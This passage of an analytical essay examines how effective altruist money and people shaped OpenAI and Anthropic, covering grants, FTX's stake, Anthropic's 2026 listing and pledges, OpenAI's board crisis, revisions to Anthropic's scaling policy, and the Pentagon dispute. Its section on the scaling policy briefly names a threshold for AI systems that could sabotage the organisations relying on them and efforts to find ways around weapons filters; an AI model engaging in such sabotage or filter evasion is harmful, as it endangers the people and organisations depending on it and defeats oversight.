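OpenAI first asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement in which Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by this influence than by the research the money would fund. In effect, it paid $30 million for a board seat, but OpenAI could spend the money on anything, so the grant also helped it build stronger models.

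Effective altruists still disagree about whether that was a good bargain. Karnofsky said in 2023 that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had done harm overall, and he thought its founders had cared more about the danger than their likely substitutes would have. Other defenders say that $30 million was trivial compared with the work of the effective altruists who joined OpenAI, but one person who made this argument also guessed that those employees had brought advanced AI forward by somewhere between six months and three years. If that guess is even roughly right, the movement's main contribution to OpenAI was staff, and the grant mattered chiefly because it made OpenAI seem to them a respectable place to work.

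Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI became financially unimportant after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft had raised its commitment to a reported $13 billion by 2023. The grant bought no shares, so Open Philanthropy had no claim on OpenAI's later profits.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

In early 2021 Dario Amodei approached Tallinn, among others, about investing in his new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million that May. The other investors included Moskovitz; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation close to the movement; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who was not close to the movement. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in.

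The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Bankman-Fried led it, and about $500 million came from FTX. Two of his colleagues who shared his interest in effective altruism, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, and so did Tallinn. The two rounds together came to

$124 million + $580 million = $704 million,

of which FTX alone supplied 71 per cent. With the others added, the linked share could have been well above 80 per cent. No other frontier lab has depended so heavily on people from the movement.

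FTX's shares in the company carried no voting rights, so Bankman-Fried could not have used them to steer it towards or away from safety. It is also hard to call the money altruistic, because prosecutors at his trial said that FTX had paid for its investments, including this one, with customers' deposits.

After the collapse, the managers of the bankrupt exchange sold the stake to repay those customers. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a firm that trades private shares, puts the holding at roughly 8 per cent and the 2024 sale at a reported $884 million. That sale covered about two-thirds of the shares, and a second one a few months later raised around $450 million more. The movement's biggest investment in an AI lab thus passed to financial investors, the largest of them an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, and the profit went to FTX's creditors.

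### What later investors were buying

When FTX failed, Anthropic had to find new backers at once. Google invested a reported $300 million within about three months. Spark Capital, a venture firm, led a $450 million round in May 2023, and Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion that September.

TechCrunch obtained a document that Anthropic had shown to possible investors in the spring of 2023. It described plans for a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of about $1 billion over 18 months. Such models, Anthropic wrote, "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The document also presented Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles, mainly as a technical advantage.

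This fits the investment claim in one respect. Effective altruists and venture capitalists share the forecast that AI will soon transform the world, and Anthropic's founders had believed it for years. But the pitch appealed to investors' fear of missing the winner. It could have persuaded someone who had never heard of existential risk, and its passage about an unassailable lead might have alarmed anyone who took that risk seriously.

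Amazon and Google's investments in Anthropic also secured them a customer. Amazon's 2023 agreement made its cloud business Anthropic's main supplier of computing and committed Anthropic to using Amazon's own chips. The arrangements have since become much larger. Augment reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the contracts published with Anthropic's stock market filing and found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash as rent for its equipment. Companies that sell chips and computing time have a plain reason to finance a company that will use a lot of both. Microsoft and Nvidia, which together promised up to $15 billion in November 2025, had the same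 reason to invest.

Venture funds mostly arrived later, when Anthropic had revenue they could assess. Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025 that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, reports that Notable Capital put about a tenth of the American part of its fund into that round. The valuation was by far the highest Notable had accepted in 25 years, and Anthropic was then trailing OpenAI. The investment has since grown about fifteenfold on paper. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Growth like this would attract investors with no interest in moral philosophy.

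Safety helped produce some of the revenue. Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic's focus on it as one reason for the company's popularity with business customers. But when a bank asks for safety, it usually means that the software should not leak its clients' data or invent a figure in a report. Research on preventing catastrophe can improve a product in these ways, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The customers may therefore be paying for a by-product of the movement's concerns without sharing any of them.

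Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, is the best evidence of how the company now presents itself to investors. Its first page gives Anthropic's public purpose as building and running advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also describes the directors' duty to weigh that purpose against profit, and a trust of people with no financial interest in the company who will generally choose most of the board. A buyer could see this as a reason to invest or as a warning that profit may not come first.

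Extinction gets much less attention. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and vaguely. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Scharpf drew the opposite lesson from the same document, which has 90 pages of warnings. Both can be right, since a prospectus may list every conceivable hazard and still treat the worst of them as boilerplate. But if executives thought that fear of extinction sold shares, the prospectus was the place to use it, and they seem to have held back, though the caution may have come from their lawyers.

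Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its public offering at $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. Any discount investors demanded for the company's unusual governance was evidently too small to spoil the sale.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and the first two rounds made up 0.5 per cent of that. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, cites a slightly earlier estimate from the data company PitchBook of $126.8 billion as of June, which would put their share at 0.6 per cent.

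Early investors get more of a company per dollar than later ones, so ownership is a better guide to who benefited than the amount invested. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic totalled about $316 billion on the day after the listing, and the seven co-founders' stakes totalled about $142 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. The investment firm Iconiq held more than $26 billion. Menlo and Lightspeed, the two best-known venture investors, held about $25 billion each, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Tallinn's holding was enough to make him a billionaire.

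Votes are distributed quite differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) notes that Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes. The co-founders together control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder questions. A critic who regards the founders as effective altruists, as Torres does, can therefore say that the movement controls Anthropic even though it supplied hardly any of the capital. That argument depends on whether the founders are effective altruists. They have their votes because they started the company, and would have much the same power if Thiel had financed it.

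### Would the labs have been funded anyway?

OpenAI is the easiest case to judge, because it could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year. It had existed for more than a year before Open Philanthropy gave it anything, and it had richer and better-known backers. By OpenAI's account, when Musk withheld his donations during a dispute over control in 2017, Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs.

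Critics often ask why Tallinn invests in AI when he is so worried about it, and he accepts that the question is fair. He gives three reasons. First, prominent AI founders can raise money easily, so if he had declined to invest in Anthropic, venture capitalists would probably have financed it from the beginning, perhaps at a higher valuation. Second, the more his shares are worth, the more he can give to AI safety. Third, those gifts are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do best, so he sees the investment as a kind of insurance.

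The argument depends on whether someone else would have funded the lab. In a hypothetical case, an investor puts $10 million into a lab, and there is a 90 per cent chance that a venture fund would otherwise have supplied the same sum. On average, he adds only $1 million to the lab's capital. His shares grow a hundredfold, to $1 billion, and he gives half of that to safety research. He has then donated $500 million while adding an average of $1 million to the capital of a company he fears. If no other investor had been willing, he would have added the full $10 million, and his investment would also have led to whatever harm came from a lab that would not otherwise have existed.

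Tallinn's critics answer that the argument overlooks the endorsement that came with his money. They say engineers take an investment by a man known for his fear of extinction as a sign that a lab is one of the good ones, an assurance that a venture fund cannot give. The cryptographer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic largely because he did not want to signal approval of its plans. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn concedes that the signal made him hesitate and that it may have helped with early recruiting, though he is unsure. He discussed the problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares before he invested. He still does not find it obvious that the world would be better if he had refused.

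Tallinn's critics also reply that if the whole AI safety community had refused to support another lab, Anthropic could have lost staff and goodwill as well as some investment. Tallinn's calculation takes everyone else's behaviour as given, which is reasonable for one investor but less so for a movement whose members advise one another on where to work and what to fund. A collective refusal would also have had drawbacks, because the founders would most likely have started their company anyway and would have owed nothing to anyone who shared their fears.

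Other AI labs' funding rounds give some evidence of what venture capitalists would have paid at the time. Cohere, founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million in September 2021 and $125 million in February 2022. Inflection, another new lab with famous founders, raised $225 million in the spring of 2022. Anthropic's founders included leading contributors to GPT-3, then the most impressive language model, so raising $124 million from venture capitalists in 2021 looks well within reach, which makes Tallinn's defence strong for his own round.

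Without FTX's $500 million, Anthropic would have raised $204 million by the end of 2022, about as much as its rivals. Before ChatGPT appeared, no venture fund is known to have offered anything close to $500 million to a laboratory without a product. FTX's money may have let Anthropic train bigger models sooner, and may partly explain why Google and Amazon found a serious company to invest in a few months later. But enthusiasm after ChatGPT's release was so great that Anthropic might have caught up within a year without the money.

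The investment claim is right about Anthropic for roughly two years, when people from the movement supplied most of its capital. One of them invested on a scale that the market probably would not have matched, and these investors' presence may have reassured recruits. The claim is a very weak explanation for the hundreds of billions of dollars that the labs have attracted since 2023, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft had sufficient commercial reasons to invest.

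Tallinn thinks that Anthropic's founders could have raised venture capital early on, but preferred investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a large part in their initial strategy. If he is right, the founders used their safety mission to choose investors and did not need it to raise money.

### The money that may flow back

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 turned hard-to-sell shares into one of the largest pools of charitable money ever promised. The money comes from three sources.

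Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of its stock, to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and may add more if the share price rises enough. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. About half of the staff take part. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the pledges and the matching shares were together worth roughly $136 billion at the offering price.

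The co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their own shares comes on top of that. It was worth $112 billion at the same price, which makes

$136 billion + $112 billion = $248 billion,

or about a sixth of the whole company. For every dollar that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, some 350 dollars are now supposed to go to charity.

Anthropic's IPO filing describes the founders' charitable pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees must wait until the spring to sell. Many gifts will go through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants to charities later and have no legal deadline for paying out.

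Nobody knows how much of the money will reach effective altruist causes. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, expects a lot of it to. He notes that Dario Amodei was involved with GiveWell from 2008, and in 2010 published his reasoning on whether $10,000 would do more good treating tuberculosis in adults or vaccinating children. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky described themselves on their wedding website in 2017 as "both excited about effective altruism". Some employees have reportedly said that their gifts will go to organisations in the movement. Shultz objects on principle to comparing lives by arithmetic, but he has good evidence that the founders' interest is long-standing and sincere. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, remembers talking with Dario Amodei about which charities do the most good when both were doctoral students sharing a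 car.

None of this makes it likely that most of the money will go to AI safety. Amodei's example was about disease, and Pollard finds that global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for gifts. Peter Singer calls the moment a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. But if even 1 per cent of the $248 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2.5 billion.

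### When the recipient judges the donor

Some of the groups that could receive this money test Anthropic's models, publish research about its conduct, or campaign over the laws it must obey. This overlap is a major reason to take seriously Williams's complaint that the movement is too close to the industry to stop it.

The simplest conflict of interest is financial. Suppose a long-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million to a group that evaluates AI models. With Anthropic's match, the group can expect $4 million. If the share price falls by 10% before the shares are sold, the group would lose $400,000. Anthropic's share price moves that much for reasons unrelated to safety. Between early trading on 19 November and the close four days later, the promised gifts that Canelakes tracks lost $12 billion in value, more than Coefficient Giving has ever granted.

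One critical report is unlikely to move the price of a company worth over a trillion dollars, so this direct incentive is probably weak. Goodwill matters more, because employees tend to like their employer and they choose where their gifts go. A group that called for Anthropic's closure would be asking its donors to pay to destroy their own savings. The group's staff can notice this without anyone threatening them, and the researchers most at risk are those who expect a gift but have not yet received it.

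The voting arrangements make this worse. Two of the contracts Rijo describes are irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei the votes on shares owned by two charities. The charities benefit when the company's value rises, but they have given up the usual way for shareholders to object to its conduct. Under the founders' own rules, according to Sataua, a founder who keeps just 2 per cent of the shares he or she held at the listing still helps decide how the controlling vote is cast.

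Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so an evaluator that took the fund's money would in effect be taking Anthropic's. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how the fund will be governed, but until it does, outsiders cannot tell who will choose the recipients. The company's political spending, such as the $40 million it gave this year to the campaign group Public First Action, is separate from these charitable promises.

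Disclosure is the oldest of several safeguards that donors and recipients have tried. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant in 2017, it stated that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that he shared a house with her brother Dario and another OpenAI researcher, both of whom advised Open Philanthropy. The disclosure was honest and let readers judge for themselves, but it did not make the people deciding on the grant any more independent.

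Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic shares, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that he would not gain personally from the company's success. This removes his private interest, but the charities he supports might still benefit if Anthropic prospers, depending on what the vehicle does with the shares.

Recipients can also refuse funding. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. A rule against corporate money does not necessarily cover gifts from a company's employees, which are now the larger temptation. If a group sold donated shares the day it received them, its reserves would at least not rise and fall with the share price of a company it evaluates.

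Tallinn's critics proposed that investors publish their doubts about a lab before buying its shares. Engineers thinking of joining could then read those doubts alongside the endorsement, and the lab's managers would know what their backers were watching for. Tallinn replied that investors outside AI very rarely worry about whether a start-up will do net harm. He thinks so many of them dismiss the risk from AI mainly because they have never had to imagine that a successful company could be a bad thing.

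### What shareholdings reveal about motives

Tallinn's behaviour since the listing is hard to reconcile with cynicism. In early December he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under control, and he called for a halt to training (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). His proposal would allow existing models to stay in use, but a halt would still greatly reduce the value of a company that investors have priced for rapid growth, and so Tallinn's own fortune. He has also been giving money away for years. The grants listed by the fund he mainly finances rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says that about half of his giving does not appear there.

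That is good evidence about one man, but it does not show what Anthropic did with his support or whether the engineers who trusted his judgment were right to do so.

The founders' motives are harder to judge. Each has promised to give away 80 per cent of roughly $20 billion, which is generous by any normal standard and would leave each of them with about $4 billion. Each has already sold shares worth some $280 million. People who cared only about money would not have made the promise, though they could break it without legal consequence. But the arrangement also lets the founders give away nearly all their shares and keep control of the company's votes, which would appeal as much to someone who mainly wanted power over AI as to a philanthropist.

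## When safety commitments and business interests collided

If a lab's safety commitments were only cover, its managers would drop them as soon as they hurt the business. The founders' charitable pledges are a poor test because the founders have not yet had to pay them. But OpenAI and Anthropic have had to choose between other promises and their business interests. These cases provide detail that a large survey would lack, but they can't show how labs usually respond to such conflicts.

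### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

When OpenAI set up a commercial company in 2019, it promised that the original nonprofit would stay in charge. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and none to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive and decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence to its technology did not cover. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and OpenAI advised them in its legal documents to think of an investment as something like a donation. Investors accepted these terms, probably because they didn't expect the directors to use their powers.

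On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining a Georgetown University research centre that it funded, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, had no role in the movement.

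The dismissal threatened an upcoming sale in which employees were to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

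Before Altman returned, *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (Matsakis and Albergotti, 2023) described a clash between directors aligned with effective altruism and a chief executive intent on growth. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner gave more specific reasons for removing him. She said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

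Sutskever gave the most detailed account under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. He testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The memo's accusations do not rely on effective altruist ideas, and Sutskever was not part of the movement.

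Other parts of his testimony do suggest a link to the movement. He recalled that during the crisis the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He also remembered her saying that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. The employees' letter attributed the same remark to the board at the time, so he probably did not invent it later.

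A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. But trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors who must judge whether a powerful model is safe depend on what the chief executive tells them. A board that no longer believes him has a safety problem even if it has no concerns about a particular product.

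The episode is strong evidence that the directors linked to effective altruism were more than figureheads. They used their power against the company's commercial interest, and at least one was apparently willing to see the company collapse. It is equally strong evidence that the nonprofit's control was a weak safeguard. That control had looked decisive on paper for four years, but it lasted less than a week once investors and staff opposed it.

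The staff's behaviour casts doubt on the idea that mission-driven employees will restrain a lab. Many had joined because of the mission, yet nearly all sided with Altman when the board, which was responsible for protecting that mission, dismissed him. Their shares gave them a reason to, but so did the board's failure to explain its decision to the staff, whose support it needed. An employee who sincerely cared about safety could have thought that OpenAI under Altman was better than no OpenAI.

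Musk's lawsuit also revealed private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017, when the founders were debating whether to set up a company. Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk, and that claiming to be committed to a nonprofit would be a lie if the founders changed the structure a few months later. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. Even the quoted passages show only that Brockman wanted to be rich and had scruples about how, not that he planned to use the mission as a disguise.

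In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. People familiar with the team told reporters that it never received anything close to that. In May 2024, both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan the following May, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, a promise that had become very expensive. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 per cent, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The foundation also kept the right to appoint the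 company's directors. The nonprofit's control survived because the two attorneys general had the legal power to insist on it.

### How Anthropic's safety framework works

Anthropic's main safety promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023. OpenAI adopted a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The original policy matched each level of capability with a level of safeguards. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous requests and better security against theft. If capabilities outran safeguards, the policy's original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

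Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It was not sure that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic (2026) describes the cost as reasonable. Dario Amodei has written that the filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. That is a real expense for a company that competes on price, but it does not threaten Anthropic's position.

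The current policy works differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. Anthropic checks its models against four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research, especially AI research.
2. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, which must explain whether their benefits justify the remaining risk.
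3. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If the argument leans heavily on the point that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve it too.
4. Outside experts review the report if it covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and if the public version leaves out important information.
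5. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It grades its own progress on them and says that they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. In the first, it has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, and Anthropic would have to match them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is a month behind. A delay would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which its leaders usually describe when they explain why they cannot stop. Anthropic remains free to pause anyway, and states in the policy that it would strongly consider doing so.

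### Three years of revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. Its changelog makes it possible to sort the changes by direction.

| Version | What became looser | What became tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; judgment in place of fixed tests and a numerical safety margin; the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards | A new threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
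| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards | Risk Reports, the roadmap, and outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing of substance | A clearer research threshold; an explicit statement that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it |
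| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A reworded threshold for novel weapons, with no obvious direction | Nothing obvious |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees, and no longer all regular staff, see the unredacted reports; a narrower research threshold | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Two of the early changes look worse together than alone. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and in the same policy revision it doubled the interval between tests. Then in May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet that standard. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes,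 arguing for the second that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the danger. But changing rules shortly before or after they become inconvenient is also what would be expected if the weakening claim were true.

The July 2026 change to the research threshold is more technical. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose AI tools triple the speed of research while a chip shortage cuts it by two-thirds, so that progress continues at its old pace. The revised policy says this does not meet the second test, even though the tools account for most of the progress. Anthropic wants to catch progress that feeds on itself, and it reasons that a steady pace suggests this has not begun. But if the shortage ended, the pace could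 triple at once, and the threshold would give no warning.

The February 2026 rewrite matters far more than any of these. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave three reasons for withdrawing that commitment. The first was that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. The second reason was that governments had turned against regulation. The third was that a company could not meet the highest levels of security alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND,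 which described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The third reason is hard to dispute, but it is an odd reason to drop the promise, because the original policy was meant for this case. It said Anthropic would not build the model if adequate security proved impossible. Anthropic has since changed its view of the consequences, and now argues that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world would be less safe. That may be true, but it was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic was recruiting staff and raising money as the company that had promised to stop.

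The first reason recalls Yew and Judge's point that labs call the science of testing immature when governments consider binding rules. Here Anthropic cited that immaturity to relax a rule it had written for itself. This makes the complaint about testing look more sincere, since Anthropic evidently believes it in private, but it also weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments that depend on such tests.

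Outside opinion was divided. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises that a company won't follow in practice. It also warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

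Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race that they now cite as their excuse. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argues that it might never have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism is fairer to some labs than to others, depending on what each asked lawmakers for. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is gentler. It sees Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as honestly concerned rather than cynical, but repeatedly constrained by the same competitive pressure.

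By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn the only promise in the policy that could have made it fall behind other leading AI labs, but it had kept the others. It paid for filters, testing and reports, and met at least one goal early. It had given itself until January 2027 to build an internal system that was at least as good as its outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its biological weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October.

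### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted some protection against their own commercial incentives, so in 2023 they gave a group of trustees special shares with the right to elect directors. The number of directors the trustees could elect grew in stages, from one to a majority of the board. Most of the first five trustees had links to effective altruism. They included Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell.

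The Trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs a data company, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In early 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who had served in the first Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. All four are experienced executives, and Narasimhan comes from a heavily regulated industry, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. The list would surprise anyone who expected the Trust to give effective altruism control over the company.

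The 2026 revisions expanded the trustees' role. They now receive regular briefings, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also needs their consent when it justifies a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals. The board must consult them on changes to the policy itself, but they cannot veto those changes.

The Trust is not known to have blocked or delayed anything. This could mean that the trustees agree with management, that they win arguments in private, or that they have little influence. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic described in 2023 as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. The OpenAI crisis suggests a more general weakness, which is that trustees who choose a board can indirectly dismiss a chief executive but can't make the company's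 engineers work for the replacement.

### The Pentagon's terms

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its weaker scaling policy, Pete Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract with the Department of War worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to drop both limits. Amodei refused. He argued that present models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons in principle.

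President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might control. The contract was a small loss, since its full value equalled about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation was much more dangerous because it could drive away every company that also sold to the military. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions might cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

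The courts have split because the government relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

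The most natural reading is that Anthropic meant what it said about the two limits. It had a week to give way quietly, its largest competitors were willing to take the work, and it was opposing the most powerful customer in the world. A company that used safety only as a slogan would have found wording that let it give way while appearing to keep its limits.

The refusal can also be read as a good business decision. Atlas Daily, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days that followed. A surrender would have appalled staff who had joined for the mission, and some would probably have left. Anthropic's revenue kept growing very quickly, although nobody knows how much more it would have earned without the designation. But in February, managers knew they were risking billions and could only guess at these benefits.

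The government saw the refusal as a supplier's attempt to give itself a veto over military operations. That description could be accurate and the refusal still sincere. The refusal is also relevant to the accusation that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Surveillance and weapons without human control are standard concerns of AI ethics, and Anthropic took its largest known commercial risk over them while loosening its main promise about catastrophe.

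Anthropic's decisions to refuse the Pentagon and to give up its old scaling policy are both consistent with a company that makes large sacrifices but not ones that would end its business. Refusing the Pentagon required only that it forgo one customer and accept a fight. Keeping the policy might have forced it to stop building better models, and its business could not have continued in its present form.

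### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, shortly after these events. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no one else to be as careful.

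Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure, but did not call it fake. In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he feared what the race would make it do later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pushing ahead.

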